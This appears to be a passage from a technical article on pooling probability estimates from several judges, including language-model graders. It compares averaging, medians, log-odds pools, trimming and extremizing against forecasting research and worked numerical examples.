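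| Correlation of errors | Pool's variance | Pool's squared error | Stated standard deviation | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 36 | 10.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.6 | 68 | 68 | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| 0.9 | 44 | 92 | 6.6 points | 9.6 points |

At a correlation of 0.6 the errors cancel exactly. The judges state 60% of their true error, and the pool's spread is right.

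At a correlation of 0.9, the pool of the same judges is still overconfident, because its variance is 0.44v and its squared error is 0.92v. The judges nearly always miss in the same direction, so their centres lie close together and pooling adds little width. Averaging would give a calibrated result at this correlation only if the judges were nearly calibrated to begin with, each stating about 92% of its true error.

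At a correlation of 0.2, the pool is underconfident no matter how overconfident its members are. Even if each judge claimed to know the score exactly (s = 0), the scatter of the five centres would give the pool a standard deviation of 8 points, but its typical error is 6 points. With five judges, this happens at any correlation below 0.375, because the formula then gives a negative s², which is impossible. For very large panels, the threshold is 0.5.

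The number of judges matters as well. These are the results for the same judges at a correlation of 0.6:

| Judges | Stated standard deviation | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 8.9 points |
| 5 | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 7.9 points |

If the average of five overconfident judges is calibrated, adding fifteen more judges of the same kind makes the average more accurate but slightly underconfident.

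The model leaves out bias. If every judge guesses too high on every question, the pool's error grows but their scatter doesn't, so a shared bias has the same effect as extra correlation.

Even where the errors cancel, the pool has the right spread only on average. Its width on any one question depends on how far apart the five judges' centres are. With a correlation of 0.6, the pool's standard deviation is between 6.7 and 9.9 points on 80% of questions. But if the judges' errors are jointly normal, as the model most naturally implies, the scatter of the centres is unrelated to the error of their average. The typical error is then 8.2 points whatever the pool's width, so the pool is underconfident when it is wide and overconfident when it is narrow. Real judges may disagree more on hard questions, in which case a wide pool would be a useful sign that the error is likely to be larger.

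Krüger calls a forecast "realistic" if its actual score matches its expected score on average. The cancellation achieves only this. It doesn't guarantee that the pool's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, because a mixture of five normal distributions doesn't have the shape of a single normal distribution.

### Experiments with people

Psychologists studied the effects of averaging people's probability estimates well before panels of language models existed. In *Understanding pooled subjective probability estimates*, Wallsten and Diederich (2001) proved what happens to the average in two extreme cases as the number of judges grows.

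In one of them, the judges' underlying opinions are independent given whether the statement is true. Under some symmetry assumptions, the average is then an almost perfect guide to whether the statement is true, but it is extremely underconfident. The statement is almost certainly true whenever the average is above 50%, even if it is only 60%.

In the other case, all the judges hold the same underlying opinion and differ only by random noise. Averaging removes only the noise, so the average settles on a fixed value that may or may not be well calibrated.

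Real panels fall between these extremes. Ariely and colleagues tested both predictions, partly by reanalysing earlier experiments. One was the study in which Swedish students compared countries. The students were reasonably well calibrated when the countries were picked at random. Ariely and colleagues averaged the answers to those questions within randomly chosen groups of 3 to 60 students, and larger groups had more underconfident averages. The mean squared gap between the stated probability and the share of statements that were true rose from 0.009 for one student to 0.034 for six and 0.056 for sixty. The typical gap was therefore about 9 percentage points for one student and 24 for sixty.

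The Brier score improved all the same, from 0.174 to 0.142, and most of the gain came with the first six students.

In their own experiment, on the populations of American cities, single participants were overconfident, and averaging their judgments improved calibration. The mean squared gap was between 0.03 and 0.04 for one person, 0.01 for groups of four and less than 0.005 for groups of 32. The calibration curves for 32 and for all 64 participants were very close to the diagonal.

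Averaging had much the same effect in both experiments, although the results look contradictory. It improves the Brier score by exactly D, so we can calculate how much the judges disagreed from the published scores. D was 0.032 for the students and roughly 0.04 for the people judging cities. By the formula above, averaging reduced overconfidence by about 0.06 for the students and 0.08 for the city judges. That was about how overconfident the city judges had been, so their average was roughly calibrated, while the students had almost no overconfidence to begin with and ended up underconfident.

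Johnson, Budescu and Wallsten (2001), in *Averaging probability judgments*, used a computer simulation to examine the effect of dependence, setting the correlation between judges' estimates themselves. Ariely and colleagues compare some of the simulation's results with the data from people. The table gives the share of statements for which the average estimate fell on the correct side of 50%. The correlations are between pairs of judges' estimates for true statements.

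| | Correlation | 1 judge | 6 or 8 | 30 or 32 | 60 or 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries picked at random | 0.40 | 82% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| American cities | 0.57 | 65% | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| Countries picked to test knowledge | 0.30 | 65% | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.30 | 73% | 88% | 93% | – |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 72% | 82% | 84% | – |

In the simulation, a higher correlation made averaging less useful. The questions that volunteers had picked to test people's knowledge are an exception. They had the lowest correlation in the table, yet averaging sixty students' judgments raised accuracy by only ten points, and accuracy had stopped improving by thirty students. Ariely and colleagues suspect that choosing questions as a test makes people's errors depend on one another in ways that a correlation coefficient doesn't capture. If so, an evaluator who measures a low correlation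 between judges can't rely on a formula like the one above.

Comparing averaging within and between people supports the same conclusion. In the cities experiment, the correlation was 0.66 between repeated estimates by one person and 0.57 between estimates by different people. Despite this small difference, averaging two people's estimates reduced the mean squared gap from 0.040 to 0.034, while averaging one person's two estimates raised it to 0.047. Perhaps a second person adds new knowledge, while a second attempt by the same person adds only new noise. Or averaging just two estimates may have little effect when correlations are this high.

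Ariely and colleagues examined what happens when everyone has the same information, using an experiment in which people learned to tell male from female skeletons by a number for bone density. The participants all had the same training and saw the same numbers, and the experimenters could calculate the correct probability for each number. Individual estimates varied widely, but the average of twenty people's estimates was close to the correct probability. Averaging alone doesn't guarantee this, and Ariely and colleagues note that similar experiments have found worse calibration, as Wallsten and Diederich's second case allows.

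W. R. Ferrell, whom Ariely and colleagues quote, argued in 1994 that averaging changes calibration systematically without improving it, and that this is a serious problem for anyone using the numbers to make decisions. Ariely and colleagues reply that a shift towards underconfidence is a virtue, because the average predicts outcomes better and the user can recalibrate it afterwards. The Brier scores support them, but only an evaluator with known answers can recalibrate, so anyone who has to act on the raw average still faces the problem Ferrell described.

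For people in that position, Ariely and colleagues offer a rule of thumb. If the experts' information overlaps only mildly, the event's probability is considerably more extreme than the average, and the user should move the average closer to 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. If the overlap is large, the user can take the average roughly as it stands. The advice for large overlap is risky, because five judges who state 60% of their true error and have a correlation of 0.9 overlap almost completely, yet their average is still badly overconfident.

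Lin and Huang (2012), in *Effects of overconfidence and dependence on aggregated probability judgments*, used a large database of working experts' judgments to compare two linear pools, one with equal weights and one that weights experts by their performance on test questions. Both pools did better than the best single expert, but they were worse calibrated when the experts were more overconfident. Lin and Huang conclude that linear pooling doesn't effectively counteract overconfidence, and suggest that widening the experts' ranges may sometimes help.

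### Why the pool needs its own check

An average of overconfident judges is calibrated only if their overconfidence, the size of the panel and the correlation between the judges' errors happen to balance. The judges' reports don't show whether they do.

Suppose an evaluator collects forecasts from five judges on many questions. Each judge states a standard deviation of 6 points, and the variance of their centres around the average is 32, so the pool's standard deviation is 8.2 points. These reports are consistent with the judges in the example above, who are typically off by 10 points and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. They are equally consistent with judges who are typically off by 14 points (v = 200) and whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, but then the pool is typically off by 13 points and is badly overconfident. All five judges share the extra error, so it moves their centres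 together and doesn't change how much they disagree.

An evaluator can usually tell which panel they have from fifty independent questions with known answers, by comparing the pool's average variance with the average squared error of its centre. If errors are normal, the average squared error over fifty questions would be about 68 ± 14 for the better panel and 168 ± 34 for the worse one (the ranges are one standard error). With only ten questions, the ranges would be 68 ± 30 and 168 ± 75, which overlap.

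The evaluator has to run this check on the pool itself and repeat it when the panel changes. Replacing one of five models with a model closely related to one of the other four could raise the correlation enough to make a calibrated pool overconfident, even if the new model is as accurate as the old one.

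## Choosing a rule for combining probabilities

Averaging is only one way to turn a panel's answers into a single number. The alternatives are just as easy to calculate, and on some panels they give quite different results. For n judges who give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, these are the main candidates:

- **Mean:** (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, the linear pool with equal weights.
- **Median:** the middle probability after sorting, or the average of the middle two if n is even.
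- **Log-odds pool:** the probability whose log-odds are (logit(p₁) + … + logit(pₙ))/n. Its odds are the geometric mean of the judges' odds, (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).
- **Exterior-trimmed mean:** the average after dropping the k lowest and k highest probabilities.
- **Interior-trimmed mean:** the average of only the k lowest and k highest probabilities.

Suppose five judges give an answer a 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 chance of being correct.

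| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.24/5 | 0.848 |
| Median | third of five | 0.900 |
| Log-odds pool | average log-odds (0.41 + 1.39 + 2.20 + 2.94 + 4.60)/5 = 2.31 | 0.909 |
| Exterior-trimmed mean (k = 1) | (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.95)/3 | 0.883 |
| Interior-trimmed mean (k = 2) | (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.99)/4 | 0.835 |

The mean is lower than the median mostly because of the judge at 0.60, who is 30 points below the middle judge. The judge at 0.99 is only 9 points above, since no probability can exceed 1. In log-odds, the distances are 1.79 below and 2.40 above, so the log-odds pool is slightly higher than the median. Exterior trimming drops both of these judges, which moves the mean closer to the median. Interior trimming drops only the judge at 0.90, who was above the mean, so the mean falls.

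When all the judges' probabilities are on the same side of 50%, the log-odds pool is at least as extreme as the mean. Here the mean gives a 15% chance that the answer is wrong, and the log-odds pool gives 9%.

None of these rules can give an estimate outside the panel's range. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* points out this limitation for means and medians in general. The choice of rule therefore matters only when judges disagree. If three judges all say 95%, every rule gives 95%, whether their joint record supports 80% or 98.5%.

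The choice of rule matters quite a lot when judges disagree. When the three independent chemistry judges split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time. The mean gives the majority's side 65%, the log-odds pool gives it 73% and the median gives it 95%. The mean is 15 points too low and the median 15 points too high, so they have the same Brier score. The median of these judges is always 95% or 5%, so it is equally confident whether the vote is split or unanimous. Over all votes, it favours the right side 90% of the time, the same as a majority vote.

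### Wild judges and near-certain judges

The next table changes one judge at a time and leaves the other four alone.

| Rule | Original panel | 0.99 becomes 0.9999 | 0.60 becomes 0.01 | 0.60 becomes 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.728 |
| Median | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Exterior-trimmed mean (k = 1) | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.909 | 0.962 | 0.787 | 0.594 |

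The median is the safest choice if a judge might have misread the question or typed the wrong number. With five judges, two can give any answers and the median will still lie within the range of the other three. Exterior trimming with k = 1 gives the same protection against one such judge. The mean has no such protection, but one judge in five can move it by at most 20 percentage points.

A single judge can move the log-odds pool by any amount, which is an advantage if that judge is well informed. A judge who goes from 0.99 to 0.9999 is claiming a hundredfold smaller chance of error, yet this barely changes the mean probability. But an overconfident judge can make the same claim, and move the pool just as far, without the knowledge to support it.

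If one judge says exactly 0, the log-odds pool is 0 whatever the others say, unless another says exactly 1, which leaves the pool undefined. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, avoid a similar problem by changing every 0 to 0.01 and every 1 to 0.99. The replacement value can change the pool a great deal. In the table, replacing a judge's 0 with 0.01 gives a pool of 0.787, and replacing it with 0.0001 gives 0.594.

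This often happens with model judges. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently reported 100% confidence, but only 79% of those answers were correct. Changing the 100% to 99% would still give log-odds of 4.6, while 79% accuracy supports only 1.3. An evaluator who has questions with known answers should use them to correct such a judge's probabilities before pooling its log-odds.

### What the disagreement means

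The mean is the number x that minimises the sum of squared distances to the panel's probabilities pᵢ, Σ(x − pᵢ)². The derivative is 2Σ(x − pᵢ), which is zero when x is the mean. The median minimises the sum of absolute distances, and the log-odds pool minimises the sum of squared distances between its log-odds and those of the panel.

Each of the two averages also suits a scoring rule. Whether the answer is right or wrong, using the mean instead of picking one of the five judges at random improves the expected Brier score by 0.019, and using the log-odds pool improves the expected log loss by 0.085. No other estimate guarantees as large an improvement on the same score, because a higher one would do worse if the answer is wrong and a lower one would do worse if it is right. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies this kind of guarantee for a wider family of pooling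 rules.

This result is tidy, but I would not choose a rule based on it because it doesn't explain why the judges disagree.

 The reason for the disagreement is usually a better guide to the choice.

Judges may disagree because their estimates are noisy. Suppose the evidence supports 0.95, and two judges miss by 2 units of log-odds in opposite directions and state 0.72 and 0.993. Averaging their log-odds recovers 0.95, but averaging their probabilities gives 0.86. Satopää and colleagues explain that because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, noise tends to push high probabilities down and low ones up, which leaves the mean probability too close to one half.

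Alternatively, one judge may be right and the other wrong. Suppose two judges interpret a marking scheme differently. An answer has a 0.99 chance of being correct on one interpretation and a 0.20 chance on the other, and the interpretations are equally likely to be right. The probability that the answer is correct is then the mean, 0.595. Pooling the log odds gives 0.83, which is far too high. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean when someone is inclined to trust the experts but doesn't know which one to trust. The choice matters most for tiny probabilities, where the two rules can differ by orders of magnitude.

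Supporters of the log-odds pool also cite external Bayesianity, the property that pooling before or after an update gives the same result. Suppose all five judges update on a flaw in the answer that is nine times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. By Bayes' rule, each judge's odds that the answer is correct fall to a ninth of what they were. The log-odds pool then gives 0.527 in either order, while the mean gives 0.383 if the evaluator pools first and 0.509 if the judges update first.

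But the flaw is also evidence about the judges. It should have surprised the judge who said 0.99 more than the judge who said 0.60, so the evaluator should now trust the first judge less. If the evaluator reweights the judges by how likely each considered the flaw, the mean gives 0.383 in either order. The property is therefore a weaker argument for the log-odds pool than it first appears.

### Trimming a pool that is too wide or too narrow

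Trimming is more useful when each judge gives a full probability distribution for a quantity. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) proposes exterior trimming for pools that are underconfident because the judges' means are far apart, and interior trimming for pools that remain overconfident because the judges are overconfident and similar to one another.

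*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Taylor and Taylor, 2023) describes two ways to decide what to trim. The evaluator can sort the judges' distributions by their means and drop whole distributions, or, for each possible value x, sort the judges' probabilities that the quantity is at most x and trim those.

As an example of the first method, suppose five judges forecast an AI model's test score. Their forecasts are centred on 48, 56, 60, 64 and 72, and each has a standard deviation of 6 points.

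| Pool | Centres kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | all five | 10.0 points |
| Exterior trimming | 56, 60, 64 | 6.8 points |
| Interior trimming | 48, 56, 64, 72 | 10.8 points |
| Stronger interior trimming | 48, 72 | 13.4 points |

These centres have the same spread as those of the earlier panel whose errors had a correlation of 0.2. That panel's linear pool had a standard deviation of 10 points but was typically off by only 6, so exterior trimming gives the pool roughly the right width.

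Interior trimming corrects little of the overconfidence when the judges' errors are highly correlated, because it can add width only where the judges disagree. When the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the pool's standard deviation was 6.6 points, but its estimates were typically off by 9.6. If the centres of that panel's distributions are spaced in the same proportions as those above, keeping only the two outermost distributions raises the standard deviation to 7.3.

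Jose and colleagues tested trimming on American and European surveys of professional forecasters and found that trimmed pools can beat the linear pool. According to Taylor and Taylor's summary, exterior trimming helped with inflation, where the forecasts were underconfident, and interior trimming helped with growth, where they were overconfident.

Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, examine judges who are overconfident and also overfit, meaning that they have mistaken chance patterns in their data for real ones. Overfitting moves the centres of the judges' forecasts apart, which widens the pooled forecast. In the paper's theoretical model, prediction intervals from the mean contain the truth too often, while those from the median contain it too rarely. The researchers recommend a trimmed average because it lies between the two.

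They tested this on random forests, a machine-learning method that pools hundreds of regression trees. Each tree predicts a quantity by sorting cases into ever smaller groups, and tends to be overfit and overconfident. Trimming significantly improved the forests' accuracy on several well-known data sets. This is encouraging for panels of models, though language models trained on much the same text may disagree far less than the trees do.

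### The record on resolved questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The rule it proposed, an extremized log-odds pool, beat several widely used alternatives. The plain log-odds pool also beat the mean and the median.

The 2022 study by Satopää and colleagues covers four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence. Thirty days before a question resolved, averaging untrained volunteers' forecasts improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Averaging reduced noise, which improved the score by 0.07, but it also pulled the estimate too close to one half and discarded some information, which worsened the score by 0.02. Larger crowds didn't remove the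 pull towards one half.

Enough trimming nearly did, but Satopää and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose how much to trim in advance from a single set of forecasts. They suggest averaging probits instead, which works like the log-odds pool but uses the normal curve to convert probabilities. This gives 0.898 for the five judges above. Trimming made almost no difference for the superforecasters, the top 2% of participants.

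A comparison on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, produced a similar ranking.

| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log loss, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights | Log loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.410 |
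| Mean, extremized | 0.112 | 0.355 | 0.127 | 0.399 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized | 0.111 | 0.350 | 0.126 | 0.391 |

Always stating 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have given a Brier score of 0.230 and a log score of 0.652. Up-to-date forecasts mattered more than the choice of rule. Recency weights improved the Brier score of each plain rule by 0.013 to 0.016, while the log-odds pool beat the mean by 0.006 when both used those weights.

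Critics of the comparison object that Metaculus forecasters were underconfident for years, particularly before 2020, so any rule that gave more extreme answers was likely to score better. The last two rows support this objection, because once both pools are extremized, the log-odds pool's lead shrinks from 0.006 to 0.001 on the Brier score and from 0.022 to 0.005 on log loss. The amount of extremizing in those rows was fitted to the same questions used for scoring, so the scores are better than a forecaster could have expected beforehand.

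A question set can favour one rule over another. On 847 Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of the probabilities scored slightly better than the log-odds pool (0.114 against 0.116), even though the probabilities it gives needn't add up to 1. For the five judges above, it gives 0.835 to "correct" and 0.083 to "incorrect". It did well because it lowers estimates, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often the answer would be "yes".

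The rules differ less when no judge is close to certain. In 1978, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. The mean and the log-odds pool performed about equally well.

The ranking can also change when forecasts contain outliers. Taylor and Taylor combined teams' forecasts of cumulative COVID-19 deaths in the United States by averaging quantiles rather than probabilities. Over 30 weeks ending in January 2021, the median was about 3% less accurate than the mean. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) reports a longer test with different screening, in which the median was 43% more accurate than the mean. The mean scored so poorly that they suspected some forecasts were outliers.

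The evidence for the log-odds pool comes mainly from large crowds whose plain average was underconfident. The evidence is much weaker for a handful of overconfident models that share their mistakes, and a more extreme answer could easily be worse in that case. The mean is a more cautious starting point for such a panel.

| Panel | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Judges differ mainly by noise, and their near-certain answers have a good record | Log-odds pool |
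| A judge may have misread the question or made a gross error | Median or exterior-trimmed mean |
| One judge is probably right, but the evaluator can't tell which | Mean, weighted by each judge's chance of being right |
| Judges often say 0 or 1 without the record to justify it | Mean, or log-odds pool after correcting each judge |
| Judges give distributions, and their pool has been too wide | Exterior trimming |
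| Judges give distributions, and their pool has been too narrow | Interior trimming, if they disagree enough |
| Judges nearly always agree and make the same mistakes | None of these; correct the pooled answer against known outcomes |

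## Adjusting the pooled probability

Two people each see one flip of a coin whose bias they don't know. Before the flip, every possible bias seemed equally likely to them. Each sees heads, and each gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will be heads. Every pooling rule turns two answers of 2/3 into 2/3. But if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and someone who knew about both flips would say 3/4. (With this starting point, the chance of heads after h heads in n flips is (h+1)/(n+2).)

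If both judges watched the same flip, a pooled probability of 2/3 is right, but if both tend to exaggerate, it may be too high. The judges' reports are identical in every case, so the evaluator has to know something about the judges before adjusting the pool.

Extremizing moves a pooled probability away from a reference point such as one half, and tempering moves it back towards that point. The usual formula multiplies the log-odds by a factor a:

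logit(q) = a logit(p)

Here p is the pooled probability, q is the adjusted probability, and a is the factor. The formula raises the odds to the power a, which extremizes the probability when a is above 1 and tempers it when a is below 1. For the two people who saw different flips, a factor of 1.58 raises the odds from 2 to 3.

| Pooled probability | Tempered, a = 0.5 | Extremized, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
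| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.997 |

Doubling the log-odds of 0.95 cuts the stated chance of error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 362.

### Why crowds tend to need extremizing

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why averages of many people's forecasts are usually too moderate. One reason is noise, which pulls the mean towards one half but doesn't affect the median of a large crowd. Yet they were surprised to find that extremizing improved the median too.

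Their explanation is that forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. Suppose a forecaster's evidence would support 90% if there were nothing else to know. She suspects there is more, so she halves her log-odds and says 75%. This is reasonable and may be what keeps her calibrated. But if many forecasters do the same and each has seen a different part of the evidence, the group is missing much less than any one member. If forecasters multiply their log-odds by c, the evaluator can undo this by setting a = 1/c, which is 2 here.

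Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 binary questions about world events from the first year of a forecasting tournament. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise and found the factor that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
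| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits the explanation. The mean needs a larger factor than the median because the adjustment also has to correct for noise in the mean. People who think they know less give less extreme probabilities. The less expert half's mean scored worst before the adjustment and best after it.

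The factors are less precise than their reported errors of 0.03 to 0.09 suggest. Baron and colleagues calculated these errors as the standard deviations of the factors they got by leaving out one question at a time. Such estimates hardly vary because they share nearly all their data. With 86 questions, the standard error is about nine times as large, or 0.3 to 0.8. The crowd probably did need extremizing, but the difference between the two halves could be chance.

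Information that one judge lacks is a reason to extremize the pooled probability only if another judge on the panel has it. If ten people know that a die is fair, and each gives a 5/6 chance that it won't land on six, their agreement is no reason to raise the pooled probability above 5/6.

### How much the judges' evidence overlaps

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) work out how the right amount of extremizing depends on the information the judges share. They assume that every judge is calibrated and that judges disagree because they use different information.

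In one of their examples, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives a 2/3 chance that the drawn coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the pooled answer should stay at 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the pooled answer should be 4/5.

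Their general model treats the evidence about an event as a large number of small pieces, some for and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each judge sees the sum of some of the pieces and calculates the probability that the whole total is positive. If the total has a normal distribution with variance 1, and a judge sees a fraction δ of the evidence with sum x, that probability is

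p = Φ(x/√(1−δ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the model to two judges who both say 70%.

| Share of the evidence each judge sees | No overlap | Half in common | All in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 76% | 70% |
| 30% | 92% | 77% | 70% |

The 92% is calculated from the sum of the evidence each judge has seen. Each judge's 70% implies a sum of 0.524 × √0.7, or 0.439. Together the two judges have seen 60% of the evidence, with a sum of 0.877, so the pooled probability is Φ(0.877/√0.4), or 0.92. In this example, the pooled probability depends far more on how much the judges' evidence overlaps than on how much each judge knows.

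Overlap doesn't determine the right pooled probability in general. In another of the paper's examples, two calibrated judges give statistically independent reports, and the right pooled probability is still undetermined. In a numerical version, one judge checks an answer's method and the other its arithmetic. Half of all answers pass each check, and passing one is independent of passing the other. Each judge assigns 70% if the answer passes its check and 50% if it doesn't.

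| Checks passed | Share correct, case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Method only | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Arithmetic only | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Neither | 40% | 60% | 20% |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated in every case. Averaging the first two rows gives 70%, and averaging the last two gives 50%. The judges also give the same pairs of reports equally often in every case. But when both report 70%, the correct probability could be 80%, 100% or 60%, depending on the case. An evaluator can't tell which it is from any number of reports without also finding out whether some of the answers were correct.

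### When the pool needs tempering

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, ask when the evaluator should make an average less extreme, which they call anti-extremizing. In one of their examples, each person now sees two flips of the coin of unknown bias. One sees two heads and says 3/4, and the other sees one head and one tail and says 1/2, so their average is 0.625.

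If the two people saw no flips in common, the coin landed heads in three of four flips, and the right answer is 4/6, or 0.667, so the average needs extremizing. If they saw one flip in common, it must have been a head, since the first person saw only heads. There were then three flips, two of them heads, and the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. The average counts the shared head twice, so it needs tempering even though both people reasoned perfectly.

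Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on three machine-learning models that predicted defaults on about a million American home loans and defects in about 73,000 used cars. It was more accurate than existing ways of combining the forecasts. A later version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that the method tempered the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. It did so much more often when some models' forecasts were above the base rate and others below it, which an evaluator can check without knowing any answers.

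Overconfidence is a separate reason to temper the pooled probability, and for panels of language models it may well be the bigger one. When the models that check chemistry answers give a probability of 95%, they are right 80% of the time. Multiplying one model's log-odds by 0.47 (1.39/2.94, the log-odds of 80% divided by the log-odds of 95%) corrects this, and three copies of the same model need the same factor.

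With three independent models, the evaluator also has to correct in the other direction, multiplying the pooled log-odds by 3 because the pool averages evidence that should be added. The combined factor of 1.41 gives the correct probabilities, 98.5% when all three models agree and 80% when they split two to one. With two independent models, the combined factor is 0.94, so the two corrections almost cancel.

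### Counting from the base rate

The formula at the start of this section treats one half as neutral, which is often wrong. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that a forecast of 40% there is more extreme than a forecast of 30%, because it is further from that base rate. Extremizing away from one half would push the 40% forecast down, towards the base rate.

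With a base rate of p₀, the formula becomes

logit(q) = logit(p₀) + a(logit(p) − logit(p₀))

The results for a pooled forecast of 40% in Phoenix are very different:

| Reference point | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 45% | 40% | 31% |
| Base rate of 10% | 21% | 40% | 80% |

If the base rate is 10% and two calibrated forecasters each say 40% based on independent evidence, the correct pooled probability is 80%, twice either forecast. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 9. A forecast of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, so each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 6. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 36, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

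Each calibrated judge's log-odds are the base rate's log-odds plus the judge's own evidence. Adding the log-odds of k judges counts the base rate k times, so the evaluator has to subtract the base rate's log-odds k − 1 times. For independent evidence, this is the same as setting a equal to k in the formula.

The adjustment shrinks quickly as the judges' evidence becomes more correlated. In Lichtendahl and colleagues' model of k interchangeable judges, each judge's evidence gets a weight of 1/(1+(k−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the judges' evidence. For five judges, the weights add up to 5 if ρ is 0, 1.67 if it is 0.5 and 1.09 if it is 0.9. These weights apply on a scale slightly different from log-odds, but they show that there is little reason to extremize the pooled probability when the judges mostly know the same things.

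Using the base rate also helped on the 899 Metaculus questions, 36% of which resolved "yes". Extremizing the log-odds pool away from 36% gave a Brier score of 0.106 and a log loss of 0.340. Extremizing away from one half by the same factors gave 0.111 and 0.351. Nobody knew the 36% beforehand, although the site's earlier questions would have given a rough estimate. For a risk with no history, such as human extinction, the base rate is in dispute.

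### A factor with a guarantee

An evaluator may know the base rate but have no record from which to fit a factor. For this situation, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) derives a factor by looking for the method that performs best in the worst case. In that case, an adversary sees the evaluator's method and then chooses how the experts' information overlaps.

The measure of success is how much a method reduces squared error compared with stating the base rate. The possible improvement is the reduction that someone who knows everything the experts know would achieve, and the guarantee is the share of it that the method is certain to achieve.

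| Experts | One expert at random | Plain average | Extremized average | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 1.58 |

The factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. If the base rate is unknown, no method can guarantee more than 0.360 for five experts, which is barely better than the plain average.

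The guarantee requires two assumptions. The first is that each expert states the correct expectation given their own information, which rules out overconfident judges. The second, which Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes, is roughly that each extra expert's information adds less than the one before. Without a condition like this, no method can guarantee anything. Suppose two experts each see one random bit, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert alone can only say 50%, but the two bits together determine the answer. Cases 2 and 3 of the two-check example break the condition in the same way.

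Neyman and Roughgarden extremize the average itself, not its log-odds, so the result can exceed 100%. For two forecasters who say 40% in Phoenix, their rule gives 10% + 1.29 × 30%, or 49%, but for a large panel with an average of 80%, it gives 131%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) also propose extremizing averages of quantities linearly away from their long-run mean, which suits a quantity such as economic growth better than a probability. Applying the factor to log-odds, as in the Metaculus test, avoids impossible answers, but the guarantee no longer applies.

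### Fitting the factor

With known answers, the evaluator can estimate the factor by Platt scaling:

logit(q) = a logit(p) + b

Platt scaling is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the pooled log-odds, with the slope a and intercept b chosen to minimise log loss. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, shows that Platt scaling is mathematically equivalent to one form of extremizing. The formula with a base rate p₀ is the case where b = (1−a) logit(p₀), so Platt scaling can find a suitable reference point from the data. Curves with a third parameter, such as beta calibration, can also correct high and low probabilities by different amounts.

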